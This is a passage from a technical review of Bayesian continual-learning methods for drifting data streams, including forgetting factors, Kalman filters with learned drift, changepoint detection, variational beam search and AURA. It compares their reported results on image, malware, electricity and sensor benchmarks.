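The 23-point gap between MESU and FOO-VB Diagonal is the best measure of what forgetting contributes, because the two rules become equivalent as N goes to infinity. MESU leads Online EWC by only three points, but does so without being given task boundaries. The accuracy column covers only the five tasks in MESU's window, so it measures tracking rather than retention.

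The best window also depends on network size, even on the same stream. Narrow networks scored highest on the last five tasks with a window of about five tasks, while a wider network benefited from a window of 20 or more. A larger network can apparently retain more tasks before old ones interfere with new ones.

Two further experiments measured retention. In the first, a network learned to sort photographs of animals into five families, with a new species from each family in every task. After three tasks, MESU had 93% accuracy on the first task, against 72% for a network with ordinary training. It also reached 74% on the fourth task before training on it, against 65%. The only comparison was with ordinary training, so the experiment shows that MESU protects old knowledge but not how it compares with other methods.

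In the second, a convolutional network learned CIFAR-10 followed by ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, with a separate head for every task. MESU beat EWC and synaptic intelligence on eight of the 11 tasks. Bonnet and colleagues then split each task into up to 16 pieces and cycled through them. EWC and synaptic intelligence deteriorated sharply, because the boundaries they depend on no longer separated one task from another. With 16 pieces, MESU outperformed plain Adam, which has no protection against forgetting, by 2 to 17 percentage points.

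The best window in the CIFAR test was N = 500,000. A window ten times longer, with hardly any forgetting, did worse. The score was average accuracy over all tasks, so a little forgetting helped even when the aim was to remember everything. This fits Kárný's argument about accumulating approximation errors, although the network's limited capacity could also explain it.

### When the forgetting factor makes no difference

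A forgetting factor can also have no effect at all. Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye (2026), in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*, studied recursive least squares with many more weights than observations. Their model turns the last seven values of a series into D random cosine features and predicts the next value from a weighted sum of them. It fits only the latest 20 observations. They ran 10,000 updates on a simulated series, once with λ = 1 and once with λ = 0.9, and recorded the average size of the prediction error:

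| Features | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0008 | 0.9899 |
| 8 | 1.3103 | 1.3308 |
| 16 | 3.1712 | 3.3350 |
| 32 | 1.5744 | 1.5744 |
| 1,024 | 0.5534 | 0.5534 |
| 16,384 | 0.5420 | 0.5420 |

With 32 or more features, the two columns agree to every digit shown because the model has more features than observations and can fit all 20 observations exactly. Every error is then zero, whatever its weight. Many parameter settings achieve this perfect fit, and the algorithm always picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which doesn't depend on λ. For example, if the only observation is a + b = 2, the smallest solution is a = b = 1 whether the observation has weight 1 or 0.9.

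The result does not count strongly against Bayesian forgetting, because the learner still forgets. It discards everything older than 20 observations, so the window removes old evidence in place of λ. The simulated series follows the same rule throughout, so there was no change to track. Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye also forecast exchange rates and electricity demand, but they set λ = 1 in every test, and their tuning chose a short window of 21 observations for both series.

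The argument also requires an exact fit with no prior. Stabilised forgetting keeps the prior at full strength and assumes noisy observations, so the learner never fits the data exactly, and discounting an old observation moves the estimate away from it. Discounting also matters when two observations have identical inputs but contradictory outputs, as can happen after a concept shift. No setting of the weights fits both, so λ determines which one has more influence. In experiments with very large models trained to zero error on a short buffer of data, however, a sweep over λ may show no effect, and the length of the buffer is the setting to vary.

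### One rate for everything

A fixed rate discounts old evidence equally whether or not it still applies. Suppose a learner tracks two unknown means, one that switches between −1 and +1 every 100 steps and one that never changes. The best rate for the first is about λ = 0.82. With that rate, the variance of the estimate for the second settles near 0.1, whereas exact updating would have reduced it to 0.001 after 1,000 observations. A neural network has the same problem if its early layers detect shapes that remain valid while the labels attached to them change. Scaling the pull towards the prior by each weight's variance, as MESU does, doesn't solve this, because variance reflects how much evidence supports a weight, and that evidence may come from data that no longer apply.

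A fixed λ also discounts evidence at the same rate in calm periods and just after a jump. For the mean that switches every 100 steps, even a learner with the best fixed λ accumulates an excess squared error of about 22 between switches, compared with about 5 for a learner that restarts at each switch. When an old regime returns after 100 steps, a learner with λ = 0.9 has to learn it again, because its earlier evidence about that regime now has less than a ten-thousandth of its original weight.

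## Inferring from the data when and how much to forget

A fixed forgetting factor is a guess about how often and how far the data will change. The learner can instead infer this from the data, because after a change it starts to see observations that were improbable under its old posterior. Some methods use this signal to adjust a drift rate continuously. Others compute a probability for each possible time of the last change, or choose at every batch between keeping the old posterior and widening it.

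The running example applies to all of them. As before, the data jump to +1 after 100 observations averaging −1, when the learner has a mean of −0.99 and a precision of 101. For simplicity, every new observation is now exactly +1.

### Learning the drift rate online

Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2024), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, track only the last layer of a network. The lower layers, called the backbone, turn each input into a list of features, and the last layer predicts from weighted sums of them. Its weights w follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of σ_w²:

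w_n = γ_n · w_{n−1} + √(1 − γ_n²) · σ_w · ε_n

Here ε_n is standard Gaussian noise. The weights stay the same when γ_n = 1, and the process redraws them from the prior when γ_n = 0. Before each update, the learner's belief changes as in the fixed-rate version, with γ_n in place of the constant a.

The coefficient γ_n has a time index because the learner adjusts it at every step. Writing γ_n² = e^(−δ) with δ ≥ 0, the procedure is:

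1. Copy δ from the previous step.
2. When the label arrives, compute how the log-probability that the learner gave it would change with δ.
3. Take one gradient step that raises this log-probability, and set δ to zero if the step makes it negative.
4. Widen the old posterior using the new γ_n, then update on the observation.

In the running example, δ starts at 0. At the first +1 the gradient is 2.41, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives δ = 0.24 and γ = 0.89. The drift step cuts the precision from 101 to 4.5, and the observation then moves the mean to −0.54. An observation of −0.99 would give a negative gradient and leave δ at zero, but an observation of 0, only one noise standard deviation from the mean, would cut the precision to 18. The learning rate therefore sets how often ordinary noise triggers forgetting.

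Classification needs an approximation because class probabilities make the posterior non-Gaussian. Titsias and colleagues encode each label as a vector of zeros with a single one, and model the vector's entries as Gaussian. All classes can then share one covariance matrix. With 2,048 features, this matrix has about 4.2 million entries, whereas separate matrices for 713 classes would have 3 billion in total. The learner returns to ordinary class probabilities for the predictions and the gradient of δ, and averages them over 50 samples.

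They tested the filter on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and scored each chunk of ten images before training on it. One stream was fully shuffled, and the other presented ten tasks of ten classes in turn without announcing the boundaries. The backbone started from random weights:

| Drift coefficient | Shuffled, backbone fixed | Ten tasks, backbone fixed | Shuffled, backbone trained | Ten tasks, backbone trained |
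|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (no drift) | 11.6% | 13.7% | 17.2% | 47.4% |
| γ = 0.999 | 9.1% | 31.9% | 16.2% | 53.0% |
| Learned γ | 11.2% | 33.3% | 17.3% | 53.5% |

Most of the gain on the changing stream comes from including any drift. Learning the rate adds 1.4 points with a fixed backbone and 0.5 with a trained one, though the latter is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about one point. The learned rate helps more on the shuffled stream, where it avoids most of the loss caused by a fixed value of 0.999. Its main benefit is that one method suits both streams. The method still requires tuning, since Titsias and colleagues searched over the starting value of γ and its learning rate.

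The same filter also did well on CLOC, a chronological stream of 37 million photographs that the learner must assign to 713 places. With a pre-trained backbone it outperformed every method it was compared with, and with a backbone trained from scratch it matched online gradient descent with replay while storing no images. On CLOC, a learned γ always did better than any fixed value. These scores measure only how well the learner tracks the current data. On CIFAR-100, γ often fell at task boundaries, which lowered the probabilities of the old classes. That raises accuracy on the next chunk but would hurt a learner that later had to classify all 100 classes together.

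Titsias and colleagues also built a version of Bayesian forgetting with a learned λ, and the Kalman filter consistently outperformed it on CLOC. The filter also needed less computation. Bayesian forgetting averages precision matrices, but prediction requires a covariance, so the learner must factorise a full matrix at every step. The computation for this grows with the cube of the number of features, compared with the square for the filter. VCL with forgetting doesn't have this problem when it uses a mean-field Gaussian, which has no full matrix to factorise.

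The whole layer shares a single γ, so all its parameters must still forget at the same rate. Duran-Martin and colleagues point to a 2024 variant by Galashov and co-authors that gives every parameter its own coefficient. Training the backbone also makes the filter's updates inexact, because the filter then combines features computed with different backbone weights. Titsias and colleagues found that the approach still works well in practice.

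### Tracking the time since the last change

A changepoint detector assumes that the stream consists of separate runs, each with its own constant parameters. Adams and MacKay (2007) derive an exact recursive algorithm for this model in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Fearnhead and Liu found the same recursion independently.

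The algorithm tracks the run length r_t, the number of observations since the last change. For every possible run length it keeps a posterior for θ based only on the data in that run. A hazard rate H gives the prior probability that a run ends at any given step, so H = 1/100 corresponds to an average run of 100 observations. When y_t arrives, the learner computes how probable each run's posterior made it and then updates the run lengths:

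P(r_t = r + 1) ∝ P(r_{t−1} = r) · p(y_t | run r) · (1 − H)

P(r_t = 0) ∝ Σ_r P(r_{t−1} = r) · p(y_t | run r) · H

A run length of zero restores the original prior. To predict, the learner averages over all run lengths, weighting each by its probability.

In these formulas the newest observation still belongs to the old run, so with a constant hazard the probability of r_t = 0 is always H, however surprising y_t was. Evidence for a change builds up over the following observations, as the new run's posterior predicts them better than the old run's.

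In the running example with H = 1/100, the odds that a change occurred at the jump, against no change at all, are 0.04 after the first +1, 1.1 after the third and 35 after the fifth. By then the restarted run has a mean of 0.83, while exact updating is still at −0.90. A fixed forgetting factor that reacted this fast would also make the estimate very noisy in periods without change.

Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on 4,050 magnetic-resonance measurements taken during the drilling of a well. The mean of these measurements jumps when the drill enters a new layer of rock. The inferred run length fell to zero at the visible jumps, and the predicted variance rose just afterwards, as it should when the learner has little data about the new layer.

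The method depends on the noise model, because an outlier looks like the start of a new run. Suppose the 101st observation in the running example is a faulty reading of +4 and the true value stays at −1. The odds of a change are then 30 to 1. If the learner has kept the old run as an alternative, two further observations of −1 bring the odds down to about 0.24 to 1, and it recovers. A version that saves computation by keeping only the most probable run length will have discarded 100 good observations after the faulty reading.

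Duran-Martin and colleagues saw such false alarms in a regression whose noise produced frequent outliers. The standard detector restarted repeatedly, and its error grew. They fixed this by giving surprising observations less weight. They multiplied the log-likelihood of an observation at distance e from the prediction by 1/(1 + e²/16), which is a half at a distance of 4 and a tenth at 12. The robust version restarted less often, still followed the true changes, and had the lowest error of the methods they compared.

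The number of possible run lengths grows by one at every step. Adams and MacKay drop the least likely ones once their total probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001, so the average computation per step depends on the typical run length, not the length of the stream. But each run length needs its own complete posterior, so 1,000 run lengths would require storing about 179 million numbers for the 89,610-parameter network of the first VCL experiment.

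A restart from the prior also discards everything learned so far. That does little harm when θ is one number, but a restarted neural network must learn again from random weights, even if the change affected only a small part of the problem.

### A change variable and a broadened prior

Li, Boyd and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, avoid the full restart with variational beam search, which gives each batch a binary change variable s_t. If s_t = 0, the old posterior becomes the prior unchanged, as in VCL. If s_t = 1, the learner first raises the old posterior to a power β below one. For a Gaussian, this keeps the mean and multiplies the precision by β, so it amounts to exponential forgetting that the learner can switch on and off.

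The learner decides between the two by comparing the evidence for each, meaning the probability that each prior gave to the new batch. With p as the prior probability of a change, the posterior probability is

P(s_t = 1) = σ( log [ evidence with the broadened prior / evidence with the narrow prior ] + log [ p/(1 − p) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For the first +1 in the running example, take β = 0.01, which reduces the precision from 101 to 1.01. The prediction for the next observation adds the noise variance of 1 to the variance of θ:

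| Prior | Prediction for the next observation | Density at +1 | Mean after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | N(−0.99, 1.01) | 0.056 | −0.97 |
| Broadened | N(−0.99, 1.99) | 0.105 | 0.00 |

The broadened prior predicted the observation 1.87 times as well as the unbroadened prior. If the prior probability of a change, p, is 50%, the posterior probability is 65%. If p is 1%, the posterior probability is 1.9%.

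A greedy learner takes the more probable option each time and discards the other. With p = 1%, it keeps the narrow prior here and at every later +1, because no single observation makes a change the more probable option, so it never detects the jump. Beam search solves this by keeping K histories of past decisions. For each new batch, it extends every history with both values of s_t, multiplies the history's probability by that of the new decision, and keeps the K most probable of the resulting 2K histories.

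With K = 2, the learner retains the history in which the change happened at the jump, and that history eventually overtakes the one with no change. These are its odds, with those of the changepoint detector for comparison:

| New observations | Broadened once at the jump, β = 0.01 | Restarted from the prior at the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
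| 5 | 10 | 35 |

At the fourth observation, the estimate of the leading history switches from −0.91 to 0.60. The learner has revised its first decision, but it can't change the predictions it made in the meantime. The restart fits better than the broadened prior here only because the original prior, centred on 0, lies closer to +1 than the old mean does. If the value had jumped from −1 to −3, the broadened prior would have been closer. In a trained network, the old weights are usually a much better starting point than the original prior.

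Histories that share most of their decisions tend to crowd out the rest. To prevent this, Li and colleagues discard the worst third of the 2K candidates, then keep at least one descendant of every remaining history. On a century of text, the method showed a single clear change in the meaning of "atom" in 1945, whereas a model with continuous drift showed a noisy path.

### Mild broadening and frequent alarms

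The method's behavior depends on β. With β = 2/3 and even prior odds, the greedy learner infers a change at each of the first nine +1s in the running example. Each time, it removes a third of the precision, and the estimate quickly adapts, reaching 0.06 after the ninth. But the same learner would also infer a change after about three in ten ordinary observations, because a slightly wider prior better predicts any observation more than about one standard deviation from the mean. In calm periods, the learner therefore behaves much like one with a fixed forgetting factor.

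When Li and colleagues predicted the movements of basketball players, the learner also detected more changes when the broadening was milder. They regard this as robustness, because several weak adaptations have the same result as one strong one. On these trajectories, changepoint detection marked the abrupt starts of new plays, while beam search also marked the gradual transitions before them.

Variational beam search therefore handles gradual change better than a detector that can only restart, but its reported changepoints depend on β and p and needn't correspond to real events. Li and colleagues acknowledge that searching over both settings is slow, and that the number of histories adds to the burden. For chemical-sensor data, they had to replace the broadening step with Bayesian forgetting, which mixes in the original prior.

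Li and colleagues report that adding the same variance to every weight, which reduces precision most for the weights known most precisely, worked much less well than raising the posterior to a power. This seems to conflict with the results of Titsias and colleagues, who found that a drift model, which adds noise, beat Bayesian forgetting. The difference in settings could explain this, since precisions vary widely across the whole network that Li and colleagues update but are more uniform in the last layer, which is all that Titsias and colleagues filter. Their filter also keeps a full covariance matrix, so it can account for correlations between weights.

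### When a bound replaces the evidence

The evidence is an integral over all the weights, which is intractable for a neural network. Li and colleagues replace its logarithm with the best value of the VCL objective, computed once with each prior. This value is a lower bound on the log-evidence, and the gap is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one. The decision is unaffected only if the gap is the same under both priors.

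The variational bound generally falls short of the log evidence by different amounts under the original and broadened priors. Suppose the learner observes the sum of two weights once, with noise variance 1, and uses a mean-field Gaussian. If both weights have a prior precision of 100, the bound is 0.00005 nats too low. If broadening has reduced the precision to 1, the observation creates a much stronger correlation between the weights. The mean-field Gaussian can't represent this correlation, so the bound is 0.14 nats too low. Comparing the bounds is therefore biased against a change, and a thousand independent pairs of this kind would add up to a bias of 144 nats. Unfinished training also lowers the bound, by an amount that can differ between the two priors.

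Large batches cause the opposite problem by making the decision overconfident. The log-evidence is a sum over all the examples in a batch, so even a small average difference per image produces a huge total. In their image experiments, with around 20,000 images per batch, Li and colleagues divided the difference between the bounds by T = 20,000. A difference of 1,000 nats, which would otherwise make the decision certain, then gives a change a probability of 51%. This keeps several histories under consideration, but the result is no longer a posterior probability in the usual sense.

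The division also makes the prior odds 20,000 times as influential. Li and colleagues set these odds to even in the image experiments, so the sign of the difference alone determined which option was more probable. With prior log-odds of −1, the broadened prior would have needed an advantage of 20,000 nats to become the more probable option. A researcher who copies p from one experiment to another without checking T can accidentally disable the detector.

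Beam search must also fit 2K posteriors per batch, while VCL fits one. On a linear model of malware with 482 features, VCL and Bayesian forgetting finished within ten minutes, greedy search took two and a half hours, and beam search with K = 6 took about twelve. Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap to repeated matrix inversions that a better implementation could speed up. For their convolutional networks, VCL took five hours, and beam search with K = 6 took ten hours on six processors. A fair reading of their accuracy comparisons across several drifting data sets has to allow for this extra computation.

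### A common framework

Duran-Martin and colleagues show that these and many other methods are special cases of one scheme called BONE (Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments). A BONE method has a model of the data, an auxiliary variable that describes the change, and a rule that turns the old posterior and this variable into a prior. It also needs one algorithm to update the parameters and another to weight the possible values of the auxiliary variable. The scheme allows generalised Bayesian updates, in which any loss function can replace the negative log-likelihood. The robust weighting of outliers is one such update.

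| Method | Auxiliary variable | Prior for the next batch | How the learner handles the possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | none | old posterior | nothing to infer |
| Learned drift | a number between 0 and 1 | old posterior pulled towards the original prior | one estimate, by gradient steps |
| Changepoint detection | time since the last change | posterior of the current run, or the original prior | a probability for every run length |
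| Variational beam search | a yes-or-no history | old posterior, with its precision reduced after a "yes" | the K most probable histories |

The table separates choices that papers often combine. Any of these rules can use VCL's projection, a Kalman update or Laplace's approximation. Comparing VCL with a changepoint detector that uses a Kalman update would change both the projection and the treatment of change. Duran-Martin and colleagues hold the model and the parameter update fixed within each experiment and vary only the other choices.

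They also combine two of the rules in a hybrid that computes ν, the probability that the current run continues. If ν is below a threshold, the learner restarts from the prior. Otherwise it applies an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck step with γ = ν. In the running example with a 1% hazard, the first +1 gives ν = 0.96. There is no restart, but the 4% chance of a change is enough to cut the precision from 101 to 12, and the mean moves to −0.80.

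They tested the hybrid against a changepoint detector that keeps one run length, a random walk with fixed noise, and a learned drift rate:

- On a classification boundary that rotates by 5° per step, the hybrid made the fewest errors. The detector did much worse, because it looks for constant stretches and there are none. Keeping more run lengths helped it but didn't close the gap.
- When the parameters drifted slowly and also jumped with a probability of 1% per step, the hybrid, the random walk and the learned rate performed about equally. The one-run detector was worst, but once it could keep more than three run lengths, its best setting beat the hybrid.
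- On hourly electricity demand, the detector restarted about twice a day until the first Covid lockdown in March 2020. It then stopped restarting and adapted slowly, perhaps because the new changes were too gradual to trigger it. The hybrid had the lowest error over the whole period from 2017 to 2020, and it and the random walk adapted fastest after the lockdown.

For the electricity test, Duran-Martin and colleagues tuned every method on the first 300 observations and did not change the settings afterward, as a learner on a live stream would have to do. The fixed random walk did well in several of these tests even though it infers nothing about change, so any comparison with an adaptive method should include it.

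In another experiment, on curves made of joined polynomial pieces, a method designed for dependent segments detected about the right number of changepoints. The hybrid detected far fewer but made better predictions. How accurately a method detects changepoints therefore doesn't show how well it tracks the data.

### Filtering whole networks, and learned latent tracking

A Kalman filter over all the weights of a network would need a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Recent filters approximate this matrix with a few directions of correlation. Chang and co-authors published one such low-rank filter in 2023, but Titsias and colleagues calculate that its number of operations per weight grows with (L + K)², where L is the number of directions and K the number of classes. With 10 directions and 100 classes, that is about 12,000 operations per weight. *Martingale Posterior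 Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) introduces several filters that need less computation. One, LoLoFi, keeps separate low-rank factors for the last layer and the hidden layers. Another keeps a single low-rank factor for all the weights and, at each step, chooses the best approximation of that rank to the covariance. This filter assumes that the weights follow a random walk, so it still needs a drift rate from another source.

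*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents AURA, a method that learns the space in which the drift takes place. AURA describes the current state of the network by a short list of numbers z, with 256 or 500 numbers in the image experiments. A second neural network, the lifting map, converts z into the weights of the classifier. AURA models the drift of z as linear and updates z as data arrive with an extended Kalman filter, which uses a linear approximation of the network's output. Each labelled example requires one update, and the computation per update depends on the size of the lifting map and the square of the length of z.

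Before deployment, AURA trains the lifting map and the drift model on many recorded streams that change in the way the live stream will. It runs the filter along each stream and adjusts both parts to reduce the prediction error after every update. This training sets the drift rates, which stay fixed during deployment, so AURA learns how the weights tend to move but does not infer from the live stream when to forget.

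Gerson and colleagues tested it on images with gradually changing corruptions, such as noise and blur. At each step, a few labelled images were available for adaptation. The table gives the classification error:

| Method | Labels per step | MNIST-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 47.9% | 41.8% | 37.4% |
| Online gradient descent | 15 | 4.5% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
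| Last-layer Kalman filter | 15 | 12.2% | 27.0% | 32.4% |
| AURA | 5 | 2.8% | 16.1% | 29.5% |
| AURA | 15 | 1.6% | 14.3% | 26.7% |

AURA performed better with five labels than both rival methods did with fifteen on every data set. The margins on CIFAR-100-C are less certain, because AURA's standard deviation over three runs with fifteen labels was 3.9 points. A method that adapts to batches of 100 unlabelled images did equally well on CIFAR-100-C, with an error of 26.5%, but it needs a full batch before it can adapt.

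The comparison favours AURA because it learned from recorded streams, which the other methods in the table did not use. Corrupted images also disturb the features, which the last-layer filter can't repair. For CIFAR-100-C, Gerson and colleagues reduced that filter to a diagonal covariance because they considered a full one over 100,000 weights infeasible. The version by Titsias and colleagues shares one covariance matrix across classes, which here would have only about 1,000 rows and columns.

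Wireless receivers are a more natural use, because engineers can record or simulate many changing radio channels in advance. Gerson and colleagues used a neural receiver for three users, which had only six known symbols per frame to adapt to a moving channel. AURA had fewer bit errors than online gradient descent and than three versions of BONG (the natural-gradient method of Jones and colleagues), which tracked all the receiver's weights. A live stream that changes in a way no recorded stream did is a harder test of whether the learned space still helps, and this test matters for any baseline meant to handle unforeseen change.

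## How the baselines compare on drifting data

Few papers run VCL, LP and BF side by side on changing data. Li and colleagues did so in 2021 to evaluate variational beam search, which decides at each batch whether to broaden the old posterior. Their results are still the most direct comparison of the three baselines, but much of the ranking is due to details of the set-up.

### Six data sets

Four of the experiments use linear models, which receive one observation at a time and predict it before learning from it:

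- Malware: 107,856 programs collected over 44 months. From 482 counts, the model predicts the share of 52 antivirus products that flag a program.
- Gas sensors: 2,926 readings over 36 months. The model predicts the concentration of acetaldehyde from 128 sensor features.
- Electricity: 45,263 half-hourly records from Australia. The model predicts the probability that the price in New South Wales has risen relative to the previous 24 hours.
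- Basketball: ten recorded player movements. The model predicts a player's next position from the current one.

In the other two experiments, Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 100 batches of photographs, from CIFAR-10 in one and the house numbers in SVHN in the other. Each batch held a third of the training set. After every three batches, they drew a new rotation, shift and scaling and applied them to all the images. They started every method from a network trained on the untransformed images and tested it after each batch.

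The table shows errors and log-likelihoods multiplied by 100, so a malware error of 13.27 means predictions are off by 0.13 on average. Lower errors are better, and so are higher accuracies and log-likelihoods. A "fresh start" learner returns to the original prior (or to random weights) at every batch.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Malware error | Gas-sensor error | Electricity error | Basketball log-likelihood |
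|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, K = 6 | 69.2% | 89.6% | 11.61 | 10.53 | 7.28 | 29.5 |
| BF | 69.8% | 89.9% | 11.71 | 11.40 | 13.37 | 24.2 |
| Changepoint detection, K = 6 | 65.6% | 88.2% | 12.93 | 24.34 | 12.49 | 23.0 |
| VCL | 66.7% | 88.7% | 13.27 | 24.90 | 16.59 | 3.5 |
| LP | 62.6% | 82.8% | 13.27 | 24.90 | 16.59 | 3.5 |
| Fresh start, Bayesian | 64.5% | 87.8% | 16.6 | 27.71 | 12.48 | −44.9 |
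| Fresh start, one weight setting | 63.7% | 85.5% | 16.6 | 27.71 | 12.48 | −44.9 |

BF beat VCL on all six data sets. It cut the gas-sensor error by more than half, the electricity error by 19% and the malware error by 12%. Beam search did even better with the linear models, although on malware its lead over BF was under 1% and it took hours instead of minutes.

BF and beam search are too close to separate on the images. Li and colleagues report margins of 0.8 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, which they computed by taking the spread among the three batches that share a transformation and averaging these spreads. The margins don't measure variation between repeated runs, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold with a new random seed.

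### Why VCL and LP tie

VCL and LP have identical scores in all four linear experiments because linear regression with Gaussian noise has a Gaussian posterior. Both projections return that posterior unchanged, so both methods perform exact updating. The two fresh-start learners also tie, because Li and colleagues predicted with the posterior mean alone. The linear experiments therefore compare exact updating with forgetting, and only the image experiments compare VCL's projection with LP's.

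VCL leads LP by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on SVHN. Only part of this lead comes from the posterior that each method carries forward, because VCL also averages its predictions over ten sampled weight settings, while LP uses a single setting. The fresh-start learners differ in the same way but carry nothing forward, and the Bayesian one leads by 0.8 and 2.3 points. Subtracting these leads leaves about 3.5 points on each dataset that can be attributed to the carried posteriors.

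LP also scored below the fresh start that uses one weight setting, by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on SVHN, so its old posterior did more harm than good. But Li and colleagues list no tuned penalty weight for LP, and Ritter and colleagues had found that their version worked best with three times the natural penalty weight. A tuned LP might have scored higher, so these results are weak evidence against the method.

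### Why a fresh start beat forgetting on electricity

On the electricity data, BF has an error of 13.37, higher than the 12.48 from a fresh start at every record. This seems odd because a fresh start is BF with λ = 0 and VCL is BF with λ = 1, so BF with the right forgetting factor should do at least as well as both.

The likely cause is tuning. Li and colleagues searched forgetting factors from 0.001 to 0.999 and chose 0.98 using the first 4,000 records, which cover about 12 weeks. This gives a memory of 50 records, or roughly a day. A factor of 0.001 keeps almost no past information and should have scored close to 12.48 on the rest of the stream, so tuning on the early records seems to have produced too long a memory.

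Other rows of the table support this reading. The changepoint detector worked best on the early records with a hazard rate of 0.9, which sets the prior probability of a new regime at each step to 90%. Its error of 12.49 is almost the same as that of the fresh start. The greedy version of beam search reached an error of 7.27 by multiplying the precision by about 0.83 whenever it inferred a change. If it did this at every step, its memory would be about six records, or three hours.

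A learner can do this well with a single half-hour of data because it nearly repeats the last label. Its noise variance was 0.01, so it fitted that one record almost perfectly. If the inputs form a vector of length 1 and barely change by the next half-hour, a learner with an N(0,1) prior on each weight predicts 1/1.01, or 99%, of the last target. Repeating the last label works well whenever successive labels are similar, as Hammoud and colleagues found with landmark photographs. Beam search had a much lower error, so there is more to learn from the electricity data than repetition.

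### Why regular, frequent shifts suit a fixed rate

Li and colleagues suggest that BF did well on the images because their shifts were fairly evenly spaced. The running example shows how much spacing matters. Suppose the true value switches between −1 and +1 at fixed intervals, with noise variance 1 and an N(0,1) prior. The table gives the long-run squared error per step, beyond the noise, with the best window or λ for each interval:

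| Learner | Switch every 10 steps | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fresh start at every step | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Recent window (2, 8 or 26 observations) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.073 |
| BF (λ = 0.3, 0.8 or 0.94) | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.065 |
| Restart exactly at each switch | 0.29 | 0.052 | 0.0075 |

A perfect changepoint detector would cut BF's error by a little more than half with a switch every 10 steps, and almost ninefold with a switch every 1,000 steps. An experiment with frequent shifts therefore leaves little room for an adaptive method to improve on a fixed rate.

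The table also assumes that λ suits the interval between switches, which is possible only if that interval stays roughly the same. Suppose a stream switches every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, then only once in the next 10,000. For BF without the prior term, the best single λ for the whole stream is about 0.87. Compared with the best λ for each half, it gives an error only 6% higher in the first half but 3.5 times as high in the second. Inferring λ could therefore reduce error much more on this stream than on one with regular switches.

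In the image experiments, the shifts came every three batches, and their typical size stayed the same because every transformation came from the same distribution. Both conditions suit a fixed λ. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.9, a memory of ten batches, so BF was still using evidence from several earlier transformations. That evidence remained useful because a rotated photograph of a truck still shows a truck. The 100 batches also contain about 33 times as many images as the training set, so the same photographs appeared repeatedly. These experiments test mild covariate shift on repeated images, and BF's strong result may not carry over to a change in the labels.

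### Newer tests against exact updating and gradient descent

Most later comparisons include one of the three baselines, or a close relative, alongside newer methods. Duran-Martin and colleagues included exact updating in their regression test with frequent outliers. Exact updating had a lower error than the standard changepoint detector until the first change, around step 100, then deteriorated sharply. If the stream had ended at step 100, the ranking would have been reversed. Their electricity and rotating-boundary tests had no non-adaptive control, so they show which adaptive method did best but not how much adapting helped.

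Duran-Martin and colleagues also tested the methods on decisions, using a simulated bandit problem in which a learner repeatedly chose among ten actions whose chances of success drifted at random. The methods compared much as they had on the rotating boundary, which the researchers attribute to the similar form of drift in the two problems.

Gerson and colleagues included plain gradient descent in their test on gradually corrupted images, where AURA came out ahead. With only five labels per step, gradient descent and the last-layer Kalman filter compare as follows:

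| Method | MNIST-C error | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.9% | 41.8% | 37.4% |
| Online gradient descent, 5 labels | 7.5% | 29.5% | 37.9% |
| Last-layer Kalman filter, 5 labels | 19.7% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Normalization from the current batch, no labels | 4.0% | 19.5% | 31.3% |

Gradient descent clearly beat the Bayesian filter on MNIST-C and roughly matched it on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, with 100 classes and five labels, gradient descent did no better than leaving the network unchanged, while the filter cut the error by six points. The filter's advantage nearly disappeared with 10 or 15 labels. Bayesian updating of the last layer seems to help most when there are few labels relative to the number of classes.

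The last row of the table gives results for a simple method that rescales the network's internal signals using the current 100 unlabelled images. It has no posterior, yet it did at least as well as the filter on every data set. The comparison isn't quite even, since the method needs a whole batch of images before it can adapt. The method is still a useful control when the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning.

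VCL, LP and BF were not tested on any of these streams. Gerson and colleagues left out Bayesian methods that update every weight of the image classifiers because those methods require too much computation.

Posterior propagation has done better on streams that introduce new categories, such as new usernames. Li and colleagues report in their later work on hash embeddings that ordinary embeddings, which store a single value per weight, forget old categories and depend on the order in which new ones arrive. Updating a mean-field posterior reduced both problems. This result supports using VCL's update to add categories, but not to track categories whose meaning changes.

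### Newer tests against replay

Titsias and colleagues combined their Kalman filter with replay in the preprint of their paper. On the CIFAR-100 stream of ten unannounced tasks, with the whole network learning, they obtained these accuracies:

| Drift coefficient | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (no drift) | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| γ = 0.999 | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Learned γ | 51.2% | 55.5% |

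Replay alone helped about as much as learning the drift rate alone, and combining the two worked best. With replay, the learned rate had no advantage over the fixed one. A paper introducing a method that uses both forgetting and stored examples should therefore report the effect of each separately, because either could account for most of a gain over exact updating.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) compares replay with plain sequential training under equal training budgets. Replay greatly reduced forgetting when the parts of a stream interfered with one another, as with successive pairs of digits or groups of airlines. On time-ordered streams with mild drift, the two methods performed similarly.

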